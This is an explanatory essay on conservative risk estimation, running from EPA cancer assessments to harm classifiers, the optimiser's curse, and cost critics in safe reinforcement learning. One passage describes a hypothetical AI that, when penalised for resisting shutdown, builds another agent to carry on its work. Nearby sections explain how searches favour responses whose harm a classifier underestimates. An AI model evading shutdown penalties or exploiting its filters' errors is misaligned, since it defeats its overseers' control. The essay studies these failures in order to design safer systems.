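Exaggeration would do less damage if it were uniform. Suppose substance P carries twice the cancer risk of substance Q, but assessors overstate the risk from P by a factor of 2 and the risk from Q by a factor of 10. Q then looks two and a half times as risky as P. If officials ban Q and people switch to P, more people will get cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that applying the same rules to every substance doesn't solve this. For example, an assessor who always uses data from the most sensitive species will exaggerate the risk more for substances that researchers have tested on more species.

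When EPA decided in 1985 to tighten the limit on lead in petrol, critics warned that the change would increase the amount of benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the danger of benzene by extrapolating from heavily exposed workers to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, it had counted only effects that researchers had documented at or near current exposures. It had also left women out of one calculation, because the study linking lead to blood pressure had found a statistically significant result only in men. These choices badly skewed the comparison against the tighter limit, but EPA's decision survived. Even the inflated benzene estimate came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and further analysis suggested that the change would probably reduce benzene emissions overall.

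Upper bounds can also lead a cautious person to choose the more dangerous of two options. Suppose one chemical is known to carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing cancer per year of exposure. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a 1 in 1,000 risk. The upper bound makes the uncertain chemical look ten times as dangerous, but its overall risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the other. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that risk aversion is irrelevant here, because a person either gets cancer or doesn't.

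Risk aversion could matter for a whole population, for example in choosing between 10 certain cancers a year and a 5% chance of 100. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that many deaths at once are worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Even if they are, a decision-maker can give large disasters more weight without changing their estimated probability. Linex loss does something similar for harm scores.

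Whipple (1987), in *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, set out three conditions under which upper bounds protect people. Overlooking a hazard must be much worse than a false alarm, controlling one hazard must not take resources away from controlling others, and removing a hazard must not create significant new ones. Whipple suggested that the ban on the sweetener cyclamate may have failed the last condition, because people used more saccharin instead.

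Finkel agreed that conservative estimates distort comparisons, and considered this their fundamental flaw. But he added that assessors who consistently use best estimates also rank uncertain risks wrongly. Best estimates remove the deliberate bias, but they are still uncertain.

### What officials do with the number

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to report a range of estimates with a probability for each, and officials to add any caution themselves. They compared this to a homeowner who might pay $200, twice the expected loss, to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire without believing a fire is likely. Similarly, people who think cancer is worse than other ways of dying can give cancer deaths more weight. Nichols and Zeckhauser also warned that some officials would learn to discount inflated estimates and rely more on affordability or short-term politics,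 making policy less consistent.

Latin (1988), in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment*, thought most officials did the opposite and accepted the estimates "as gospel". He quoted an exchange at a 1985 symposium. Roy Albert, who chaired EPA's Carcinogen Assessment Group, said officials seemed to want to know only whether a substance was a carcinogen. Peter Preuss, a scientist at another federal agency, asked whether Albert was going to tell them "it's 0.03 of a carcinogen".

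If Latin is right, the decision-maker might not use the whole uncertainty even when the scientists supply it. He therefore argued that the scientists should sometimes build caution into the estimate. He thought this might be appropriate when very many people are exposed, when a substance is too new to have a track record, when early evidence suggests it is unusually potent, or when safer substitutes exist. He saw no reason to do it when the science can provide reliable estimates.

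Latin's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The symposium exchange suggests that officials ignored the qualifications attached to a single number. We can't infer from it what they would have done with a few clearly stated probabilities, which they seldom received. Still, both accounts of how officials behave are a problem for upper bounds, because if some officials discount the number and others take it literally, nobody knows how much protection the margin provides.

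### Value judgments in "best" estimates

Finkel and Latin also denied that switching to best estimates would remove value judgments from the science. Finkel argued that choosing any central estimate involves a judgment about how bad it is to err in each direction. Statistical theory supports this, since the mean is the best estimate under squared-error loss and the median is the best under absolute-error loss.

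Latin gave the example of California health officials who used data on mice to estimate the danger of benzene to people. Depending on how they scaled the dose, their estimate was 14, 170 or 580 cancers per million people for each part per billion of benzene in the air. They chose the scaling that gave 170 because it was near the middle of the proposed range. Latin objected that they gave no scientific or policy reason for preferring the middle.

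Somebody would still have to decide how plausible each of the three scaling rules is before putting a distribution over them. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that for some questions the only option was to ask several experts for their subjective probabilities. But disagreements about these probabilities are at least about biology, and officials can argue about error penalties separately.

Latin's study of EPA's benzene assessment shows how hard it can be to tell what margin an estimate contains. EPA cautiously assumed that no dose of benzene is safe. But it averaged three studies instead of relying on the most worrying one, and it applied results from healthy white men to everybody, including children and sick people. EPA called its estimates "plausible, if conservative" in one document and "plausible, if not conservative" in another.

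Hidden judgments can also make estimates less cautious. In 1982, a senior EPA official decided that formaldehyde posed too small a cancer risk to regulate. He assumed, among other things, that low doses were safe and that people would avoid high doses because the fumes are unpleasant. After he left, EPA reopened the question and in 1984 concluded that two categories of sources should be regulated. Latin feared that officials could make ideological decisions of this kind more easily by presenting them as science.

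Finkel also wanted to keep some margin because assessments left out real dangers. Assessors usually ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot water in the shower. They also assumed that people vary no more in sensitivity than inbred laboratory rodents. For about two dozen substances, scientists had good enough data on both animals and people to check the predictions. One research group found that, on average, cautious extrapolations from animals agreed fairly well with the cancer rates in people. So the estimates may not have been as inflated overall as their critics thought. But agreement on average doesn't mean that the omissions and the margins cancel out for any particular substance.

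Finkel proposed that scientists report all the possible values of a risk and how likely each one is, rather than a single number, and that officials then openly choose how cautious to be. He used the example of methylene chloride, a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. EPA had cut its estimate of the solvent's potency by a factor of nine, but an analysis of the full uncertainty suggested that, if EPA wanted only a 5% chance of the estimate being too low, it might have needed to raise it by a factor of 1.5. Finkel acknowledged that these analyses are expensive and sometimes hard to explain, and that interested parties can subtly manipulate them.

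Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to report probabilities, so the two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. They differed mainly over how officials should use those probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have officials use the mean for most health risks, while Finkel would let them choose how cautious to be in each case.

### Official practice since then

EPA has kept its cautious assumptions. Under its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005), which replaced the 1986 version, estimates should be "more likely to overstate than understate" a risk. In 1994, a committee of the National Research Council considered how EPA should choose its default assumptions but didn't reach a consensus. Some members wanted assumptions that were both plausible and protective, while others emphasized plausibility.

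However, EPA conceded in the 2005 guidelines that officials may find it difficult to tell how much protection an estimate contains if scientists use only one set of procedures, and it encouraged scientists to try well-supported alternatives too. For significant decisions, EPA also asked for central estimates together with bounds where practicable. This is part of what Finkel proposed, but the bounds remain hard to interpret. EPA has described its upper bounds on cancer risk as "not true statistical confidence limits", because they depend on assumptions about low doses that nobody can quantify.

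The current US administration wants less caution in the estimates. The White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), an executive order, requires federal agencies to document uncertainties and how they spread through a model. It also lets agencies rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. The White House cited, as an example of what to avoid, fisheries officials who used a worst-case projection of the right whale population that they thought was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the officials' opinion.

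In July 2026, EPA proposed a new review of the risks from "forever chemicals" in sludge that farmers use as fertiliser. *EPA takes fresh look at 'forever chemicals' on farmland* (Heller, 2026) reports that EPA said the previous administration's draft assessment had relied mainly on the worst hypothetical scenarios. The dispute over whether caution belongs in the estimate or in the decision continues, and officials can still change a policy by changing the assumptions behind an estimate.

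### Margins in a harm classifier

Margins can accumulate in harm boundaries as they do in cancer estimates. Suppose four teams work on a system and each believes that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The team that writes the labelling rule tells annotators to mark doubtful cases as harmful, which triples the odds of harm that the classifier learns. The training team gives harmful examples three times the weight of harmless ones. The product team lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. The team that writes the constraint adds log 3, or about 1.1, to each log-odds score before comparing it with that threshold.

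| Margins included | Implied badness of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Chance of harm above which the system forbids a response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Labelling rule | 3 | 25% |
| Labelling rule and training weights | 9 | 10% |
| Labelling rule, training weights and threshold | 27 | 3.6% |
| All four | 81 | 1.2% |

Nobody chose a ratio of 81. If the right ratio is nine, the first two margins already provide all the caution the system needs.

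Conservative estimates can also exaggerate some kinds of harm more than others, which can distort decisions based on them. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently of the others, and a response counts as harmful if anyone flags it. This rule mislabels about 14% of harmless responses with three annotators and about 40% with ten. A developer who assigns more annotators to questions about weapons than to questions about fraud would therefore exaggerate the danger of the weapons questions more. A separate threshold for each topic could correct this. Correcting it is harder in a cost model that puts every kind of harm on one scale, because the system may use that scale to choose between responses.

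Latin's doubts about officials apply less to software. A program set to forbid anything with more than a 10% chance of harm won't ignore the probability or treat a best guess as certain, but the people who configure it might. If customers leave the threshold at 50% whatever the developer advises, the developer can still produce the effect of the 10% rule by giving harmful examples nine times the weight in training. The standard constraint on average cost is similarly limited because it uses one number for each response, so a conservative score may be the only way to take B's greater uncertainty into account.

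A developer who adds a margin for these reasons can choose one that others can undo. Anyone who knows that training multiplied the odds of harm by nine can divide the odds by nine to recover the original probability. A 90% quantile is not enough on its own to recover the probability, as responses B and C show.

Cancer researchers usually can't observe the effects of low doses, but developers can run labelled examples through the whole system and find the probability of harm at which it starts to block them. This test measures the combined margin, whatever each team intended. The test works best for common harms with reliable labels. For rare disasters, such as a chatbot helping somebody make a biological weapon, there may be no outcomes to check the estimates against, and the developer is in much the same position as EPA. Finkel's concern about omitted hazards also applies. For example, a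 classifier that judges each response separately may miss a plan that a user assembles from many harmless-looking answers. A margin on each response might catch some of these plans, but the developer would have little basis for choosing its size.

The concern that exaggerated risks take resources from more serious ones applies to AI mainly when a system has human reviewers, whose time is limited. An automatic filter needs almost no extra resources to block one more response. A chatbot can also refuse, which is usually low-risk, whereas farmers may switch to a worse pesticide if a regulator bans the one they use.

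The EPA allows quick screening assessments to use worst-case assumptions that would not be appropriate in a full assessment. Similarly, the first classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* can flag messages readily because a false alarm only leads to a second check.

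## How optimisation makes unbiased harm estimates too low

The separation argument requires that errors in the estimates don't influence which cases the system acts on. Searching for responses with low harm scores violates this requirement, because the search also selects responses that score low only through error. Even an unbiased cost model therefore underestimates harm, on average, among the responses the system uses.

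### The optimiser's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the recommended option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

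With harm, the system looks for the lowest estimate, so the error goes the other way. If several acts have the same true cost and the errors are as above, the results are:

| Number of acts compared | Average error of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.56 |
| 3 | −0.85 |
| 10 | −1.54 |
| 100 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | −3.24 |

If ten acts all have a true harm score of +1, the one that looks least harmful has an average estimate of −0.54, which is on the permitted side of the boundary.

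The general result doesn't depend on normal errors or equal true costs. Let Cᵢ be the true harm of act i and Ĉᵢ its unbiased estimate. The lowest estimate can never be higher than the estimate for any particular act j, so its average can't be higher than Cⱼ. This holds for every act, including the least harmful one, and therefore

E[min Ĉᵢ] ≤ min Cᵢ.

On average, the lowest estimate is strictly below the lowest true harm whenever errors sometimes change which act looks least harmful. If every estimate has the same error, the ranking never changes and there is no optimiser's curse. The system may also choose an act that isn't the least harmful, which widens the gap between the chosen act's estimated and true harm.

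The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The average disappointment is 0.54 if neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 if they are two apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. (The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.) A search that generates many rewordings of one answer is close to the worst case in this respect, because the rewordings are nearly equal in true harm. But a cost model probably makes similar errors on similar wordings, which weakens the curse.

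Searches also tend to pick the options with the noisiest estimates, as Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Goodness estimate biaser*, a wiki entry on AI alignment. Suppose a search compares twenty responses. Ten have harm estimates with a standard deviation of 0.2, like response A's, and ten have estimates with a standard deviation of 1.0, like response B's. All twenty have a true harm score of +0.5, so the system should forbid them all. The lowest estimate in the first group averages +0.19, which is still forbidden, while the lowest in the second group averages −1.04. The search picks a response from the second group about 99% of the time.

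A chatbot usually searches for the most rewarding response that passes the harm boundary, rather than the least harmful response, but this search also favours responses whose harm is underestimated. Suppose a harmful answer would earn the highest reward, and the search generates 100 versions of it. Each version has a true harm score of +1, where scores below zero pass, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single version has a 2.3% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 100 passes is 90%.

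### How the error spreads during learning

An agent that acts over many steps needs to predict the total future cost of an action as well as its immediate cost. It does this with a cost critic, a network that estimates all the cost still to come. Critics usually learn from their own later predictions instead of waiting for the task to end. The target for each prediction is

cost now + γ × predicted cost from the next step on,

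where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives distant costs less weight.

If the agent intends to take whichever next action has the lowest predicted cost, the optimiser's curse makes the target too low. The critic learns this error, which then carries into the target for the previous step, where choosing the lowest prediction adds another. Suppose that at each step an agent has ten actions with the same true future cost, and that the predictions have fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each choice adds an error of about −0.15. Ten steps earlier, the accumulated error is about −1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, it eventually levels off at about −15, so a true cost of 35 would look like 20. This is an extreme case, because real errors are partly shared between actions and new experience corrects some of them.

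Most constrained reinforcement learners adjust the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) in small steps toward lower predicted cost, rather than comparing a list of actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that this also makes the cost estimates too low. They adapt a result about overestimated reward, which holds if the steps are small enough and the critic (the model that predicts cost) doesn't already tend to overstate cost.

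Errors in cost estimates can also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a reward estimate can be far from the true value and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly. The value of a cost estimate itself has to be accurate because training compares it with a limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, training lowers the penalty on cost when it should raise it.

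### Ensembles of cost critics

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, a standard method that learns partly from data collected by earlier versions of the policy. They measured the current policy's true cost by running it for 100 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and averaging the discounted costs. On both of their example tasks, the critic severely underestimated this cost and the agent often broke the cost limit.

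They replaced the single critic with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The harm estimate becomes

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions.

This is an approximate upper confidence bound. It adds most where the networks' estimates differ most, which tends to be where the agent has little experience. Wu and colleagues used four networks for simulated running robots with a speed limit and six for robots navigating around obstacles. They set k to 0.5 on every task except one, where they used 0.8. They also changed the penalty on cost to stop the policy from oscillating around the limit.

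Setting k to zero and changing nothing else led to many more violations, and on two of the navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. Larger values of k generally reduced cost, but values that were too large also reduced reward. The comparison with k at zero is stronger evidence for the bound than the full method's better results against other algorithms, which could also come from the modified penalty.

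In the two tasks that Wu and colleagues examined closely, the bound became less conservative during training, as the networks came to agree and the estimate approached the true cost. But in one of these tasks, the bound failed to overestimate cost early in training, when caution should matter most. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs in that task, which makes them hard to learn. Networks trained on the same few costly events can agree on a wrong estimate.

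Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an advertising platform, where a policy bid on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and was supposed to meet each one's target return. In the last of four weeks, it brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. Although its formula included an upper bound, it still missed advertisers' targets 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods.

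Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, used a similar bound for agents that learn only from a fixed dataset and can't collect new experience to correct their mistakes. Their agents stayed under a cost limit of 10 on all four running tasks in their main comparison. CPQ, another method that deliberately overestimates cost, earned less reward on all four tasks and exceeded the limit almost fifteenfold on one. Guo and colleagues also kept their agents close to the behaviour in the dataset, so the bound may not be the only reason for these results.

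### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues measured the underestimation more precisely by comparing critics' cost estimates with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes. They tested two established methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, which uses a feedback controller to adjust the penalty on cost. Both consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training.

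Their own method, MICE, raises cost estimates near states that have already proved unsafe. The agent stores the costly states that the previous version of its policy visited. When it reaches a new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates an extra cost,

cᴵ = √(sum of ξ/(d² + ξ)),

where d is the distance to each stored state and ξ is 0.001. A stored state identical to the current one contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. After rescaling cᴵ, the method multiplies it by an adjustable factor β and adds it to the immediate cost from which the critic learns.

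A correction then pulls the estimate back toward the truth. Let ε be the critic's current estimate minus the true cost. After the nth update, the new factor is

β′ = max{γⁿ(β − αε/cᴵ), 0},

where α is the critic's learning rate. If the estimate is too low, ε is negative and the expression in brackets rises. If it is too high, the expression falls. The term γⁿ shrinks toward zero as updates accumulate, so the extra cost eventually disappears. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true cost under idealised conditions, which include a finite number of states and infinitely many visits to each.

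In practice nobody knows the true cost, so Gao and colleagues estimate it from the costs the current policy incurs. This is easy in a simulator that reports every cost exactly, but a chatbot developer would need reliable harm labels for the chatbot's latest responses.

The main experiments covered eight tasks. In four, simulated vehicles had to reach a goal or drive in circles without entering hazards or leaving the permitted area. In the other four, simulated robots ran along a straight line under a speed limit. The cost limit was 25. The researchers trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds. They compared MICE with PID Lagrangian and three other methods, two of which aim for zero violations.

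MICE reduced violations on the navigation tasks while earning similar or higher reward. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. It respected the limit about as well as the two zero-violation methods and earned more reward. PID Lagrangian earned more than MICE on one running task, but only by exceeding the limit. Gao and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of violations, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine. They also found that the critic's average error was close to zero, which is more direct evidence that the method works as intended.

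Gao and colleagues also trained two critics and used the higher estimate, the reverse of a common remedy for overestimated reward. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They think some underestimation remains because the two critics' errors are still correlated, but even independent critics wouldn't be enough if the search were strong. For ten equally harmful acts and errors with a standard deviation of 1, using the higher of two independent estimates shrinks the average error of the lowest score from −1.54 to about −0.7. Using the higher estimate doesn't help if both critics always make the same error.

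### Adding a constant instead

A simpler fix for underestimated cost is to add a fixed amount to every estimate. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing MICE's memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. The constants reduced reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. MICE achieved higher reward and fewer violations than any of the constants.

Adding 5 to every estimate of total cost loses reward because it has the same effect as lowering the limit from 25 to 20. The agent gives up reward everywhere, even where the critic was already accurate. The addition also gives the agent no information about where the danger is. If the critic wrongly predicts that a route through a hazard will cost less than a route around it, the hazardous route still looks better after both predictions rise by 5. According to the theory of asymmetric loss, constant shifts are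 also inefficient when some estimates are much less certain than others.

A constant of 5 gave more violations than 3, which is harder to explain because a stricter limit should normally produce fewer. The larger constant may strengthen the process that causes the underestimation. When the estimated cost is over the limit, the CPO version of MICE stops pursuing reward and only reduces estimated cost. A larger constant puts the agent in this mode more often, and choosing actions for their low estimated cost favours those whose cost is underestimated. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The difference could also be partly chance, since it comes from few training runs.

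Either way, the experiment suggests that a safety margin should not be judged by its size. A developer who responds to too many violations by increasing a flat margin may make the system less useful without making it any safer.

### Overestimates that nobody corrects

When an agent underestimates the harm an action would do, it tends to take the action and discover the mistake, although it may do harm in the process. When it overestimates the harm, it avoids the action and may never find out, so the error can last longer. However, Gao and colleagues note that overestimates have the advantage of spreading less through learning, because the agent rarely chooses the actions they apply to.

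*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in a simulated maze with two paths. The short path usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present, and the long path always costs 4. The average cost in the worst 5% of episodes had to stay at or below 5, so the long path was the right choice. A cautious learner found it in 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, but in only 30% when the guard appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither path, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to an overestimate of the long path's cost.

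McCarthy and colleagues fixed the problem by having the agent explore with a lower confidence bound on cost, which is the ensemble average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The agent still learned its final policy under the cautious rule, and it found the long path in 100% and 80% of runs. So the best bias for gathering data may be the opposite of the best bias for acting. This works in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safe exploration, and a developer wouldn't want a deployed chatbot to try out possibly dangerous answers to see what happens.

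High estimates can also reduce reward after training. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues left an agent's policy unchanged and added a filter that makes it less likely to take actions whose predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget, using the highest prediction from an ensemble of critics. After a short period of adaptation, the filtered agent earned more reward on four of five tasks, with equal or lower cost on all five. On the fifth task, the filter cut cost by 81% and reward by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the filter was too conservative on that task because its model of the environment was least accurate there.

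They also varied the number of candidate actions the filter considered, from 4 to 32. On the two running tasks, larger sets increased both reward and cost. The optimiser's curse would have this effect, but a larger set may also just contain more actions with both high reward and high cost.

### Adding a bias or removing one

Whether an upward adjustment makes a harm estimate conservative depends on the search. Suppose again that a response has a true harm score of +0.5 and that the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. A developer adds some amount to each estimate before a search compares ten such responses.

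| Amount added | Average error for a single response | Average error for the lowest of ten | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.54 | 97% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.04 | 82% |
| 1.54 | +1.54 | 0 | 19% |
| 2.5 | +2.5 | +0.96 | 1% |

Adding 1.54 makes the estimate very conservative for a response picked at random, but right on average for the response that looks least harmful. Someone who checks the cost model on randomly chosen examples would therefore conclude that it exaggerates harm, even though it is unbiased on the responses the search selects.

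MICE mostly removes a bias, because its correction aims for an average error of zero under the current policy, though Gao and colleagues also argue that some overestimation is useful in dangerous regions. Wu and colleagues deliberately encourage overestimation. Their bound exceeded the current policy's true cost for much of training, so it did more than cancel the effect of selection. Kwon and colleagues use the highest estimate from an ensemble of critics, which could either remove the bias or overestimate the cost, depending on how much the critics disagree and how many actions are compared.

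After the selection bias is removed and the average error is zero, a harmful response still gets through 19% of the time in the table. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the system needs a further margin, and the separation argument's reasons for putting that margin in the decision rule still apply. The correction for selection belongs in the estimate, because without it the decision rule receives a wrong number.

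But the cost model may be the wrong place for that correction. The right amount to add is 0.56 standard deviations if a product compares two responses and 3.24 if it compares a thousand, and the model's developer might not know how many it will compare. The team that builds the search does know, and it can test the responses the search selects.

A system can also choose a response with one model and estimate its harm with another. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the chosen response is unbiased, because its errors didn't affect the choice. Double Q-learning, an older method, uses this idea to avoid overestimating reward. Gao and colleagues explain that it works less well when the policy changes slowly, because the two sets of estimates remain similar. The two-model approach also stops working if the system keeps generating responses until one satisfies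 the second model, because the search then selects for the second model's errors too.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. The system starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing the estimates, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with each estimate. It then chooses between the options by their posterior means, the averages of the updated distributions. *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (Muehlhauser, 2011) summarises the procedure for a general audience.

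Suppose the true harm scores of the candidate responses are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate x has an independent normal error with variance σ². The posterior mean is

m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The estimate moves toward the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. With m = 1 and both variances equal to 1, w is one half. The lowest of ten raw estimates averages −1.18. The posterior mean and the true harm for that response both average −0.09, so on average the raw estimate is 1.09 too low and the posterior mean is correct.

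This works because the posterior mean is already the average true harm given the estimates. The system chooses using those same estimates, so its choice adds no information about their errors. An unbiased estimate needn't equal that average, because unbiasedness only means that repeated estimates of one true value average out to that value. The 31% chance that response B is harmful relied on this property of the posterior mean, because the calculation assumed that B's true score was spread evenly around its estimate of −0.5. Unbiasedness alone doesn't justify that assumption.

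If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order. It can still change the decision, because the system compares the lowest score with zero. When the noise varies, the order can change as well. With the same prior, response A's estimate moves from −0.5 to −0.44, while B's moves to +0.25. The system now forbids B without any deliberate conservatism, because +0.25 is the best guess.

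But shrinkage can also make a system less cautious. If most candidates are clearly harmless and the prior mean is −2, B's estimate falls to −1.25 and A's only to −0.56, so B looks safer than A. This is reasonable if B is a typical candidate, but dangerous if B came from an attacker or a search for high reward and the developer took the prior from ordinary traffic. The prior has to describe the responses that the search considers.

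The remedy removes the curse only if the prior and the assumed noise are right. A prior that is too flat leaves some of the bias, and a completely flat one leaves the raw estimates unchanged. In the example with ten responses, a developer who believes the true scores have a standard deviation of 2, when it is actually 1, will shrink the estimates too little. The winner's estimate will average −0.74, which is still 0.65 too low.

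Developers can partly avoid guessing the prior by estimating it from the scores themselves with a hierarchical model. If the scores have a variance of 2 and the errors are known to have a variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1. According to the retrospective blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used a model of this kind, as did a similar paper published a year later. Mudd and colleagues developed a shrinkage method for large-scale use in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), and tested it in simulations and on real data at Meta. The method had less bias than existing ones, and its intervals contained the true value more reliably, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But a harm boundary under attack may violate the assumptions in ways that these tests didn't cover.

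### Errors that are not noise

Ensembles and shrinkage mainly address random error. Yudkowsky is more concerned about systematic errors that a powerful search would find. He uses the term "goodness estimate biaser" for anything that foreseeably makes an AI system's plans worse than the system estimates, and he says the estimate should be unbiased. The optimiser's curse is one example, and he argues that two other AI alignment problems work similarly.

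One way this happens is edge instantiation. An imperfectly learned measure of value may be accurate for ordinary plans, but the plan with the highest score is likely to be an extreme one, where the measure's gaps matter most. If a cost model leaves out some kind of harm, the search doesn't penalise that harm, and the chosen plan may include a lot of it in exchange for a little more reward. The same problem occurs when training optimises a learned reward too strongly.

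The other is the nearest unblocked strategy. If developers penalise an AI system for resisting shutdown, a strong search might find a plan in which the system lets its own hardware be shut down but first builds another agent to continue its work. The system can find such a plan without intending to get around the rule, just by looking for the best-scoring plan that the rule fails to cover. MICE could have this weakness too, because it raises cost only near states the agent has already found to be unsafe.

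Yudkowsky's entry offers no measurements, and he describes these difficulties as "alleged". But his argument does show a limit of the statistical remedies. If every critic in an ensemble omits the same category of harm, their estimates will agree and the upper bound will add no margin for it. A prior fitted to the scores won't help either, because the scores don't include the missing harm.

Yudkowsky therefore suggests changing how the AI searches for plans. He mentions mild optimisation, which means not pushing for the best score, and conservative strategies, which keep to familiar kinds of plan. Mild optimisation also reduces the ordinary optimiser's curse. If 100 acts are equally harmful and the errors in their harm estimates have a standard deviation of 1, choosing the act with the lowest estimate gives an average error of −2.5. Choosing at random among the ten lowest gives about −1.7.

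## Errors in inputs and labels

A search makes harm estimates too low by selecting favourable errors, but errors in the training data make some estimates predictably wrong before any search begins. A label error teaches the model a wrong answer, as when an annotator marks a harmful response as harmless. An input error describes the case wrongly, as when a robot's sensor records the wrong force for an impact. Extra caution can make up for only some of these errors.

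### Why noisy inputs flatten the fit

Suppose that harm y depends on the severity x of an act, with y = βx + e, where e is random scatter. The developer cannot record x exactly and instead records w = x + u, where the measurement error u averages zero and is unrelated to x and e. Fitting a straight line by least squares gives a slope of Cov(w, y)/Var(w), the covariance of the two recorded quantities divided by the variance of the input. Here

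Cov(w, y) = Cov(x + u, βx + e) = β·Var(x), and

Var(w) = Var(x) + Var(u),

so the fitted slope is

β × Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(u)).

The noise spreads the data points horizontally without changing the harm that goes with them, which flattens the fitted line, an effect statisticians call attenuation. A larger sample does not correct this, because it only brings the covariance and the variance closer to the values in this formula. Since the flatter line still passes through the average case, it understates the harm of severe acts and overstates the harm of mild ones.

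For example, suppose a warehouse robot's model predicts harm from the severity of an impact. Severity is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, harm equals severity, and the robot must not cause harm above 1. During training, a sensor recorded severity with an error that also had a variance of 1. The fitted slope is then 0.5 instead of 1. With 10,000 training examples, its standard error is only about 0.005, even though the estimate is 0.5 too low.

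Now suppose the company installs accurate sensors but keeps the old cost model. The model scores an impact of severity 1.5 at 0.75 and allows it. It forbids only impacts above severity 2, which are 2.3% of the total, when it should forbid the 15.9% above severity 1. As an unintended result, it allows about 86% of the impacts it should forbid.

### Neural networks and a proposed correction

Most of the evidence that this happens in machine learning comes from astronomy, where models infer the properties of stars from noisy measurements of their light. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, derived the formula above and checked it in simulations. The range of the predictions shrank by only 1% when the true inputs had ten times the spread of the measurement errors, but by half when the spreads were equal.

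A neural network with thousands of adjustable weights can still fail to learn the true relationship. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a small network on 1,000 simulated examples and found that it followed the same curve as a straight-line fit. Penalising large weights, a standard way to stop a network from memorising its data, made no difference. Ting also argues that averaging over many plausible sets of weights leaves the bias in place, because every version learns from the same noisy inputs. The same reasoning applies to ensembles of cost critics, whose upper bounds add little margin for an error that all the critics share.

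Ting's correction, called LatentNN, treats the true input of each training example as another unknown. Training adjusts the network f and an estimated input zᵢ for every example i so as to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − f(zᵢ))²/σ_y² + Σ (wᵢ − zᵢ)²/σ_w²,

where σ_y and σ_w are the standard deviations of the errors in the labels and inputs. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps each estimated input close to the recorded one. If the inputs are known to be noisy, the second term is weak, and the estimates can move further to fit a consistent relationship.

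With a single input, LatentNN recovered the full slope on average, even when the noise was as large as the signal. With three related inputs at that noise level, Ting found that it recovered about 70% of the slope, compared with 20% for an ordinary network. On simulated spectra of stars, it recovered at least 95% of the slope with 10 or 30 measurements per star, but only about half with three very noisy measurements.

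The method requires knowing the sizes of the errors in advance. Setting σ_w too low leaves some attenuation, and setting it too high can make the slope too steep. The method also adds one unknown for each input of each training example. Ting gives a version for classifiers but tests the method only on numerical predictions, and none of the data involve harm or people trying to evade a filter.

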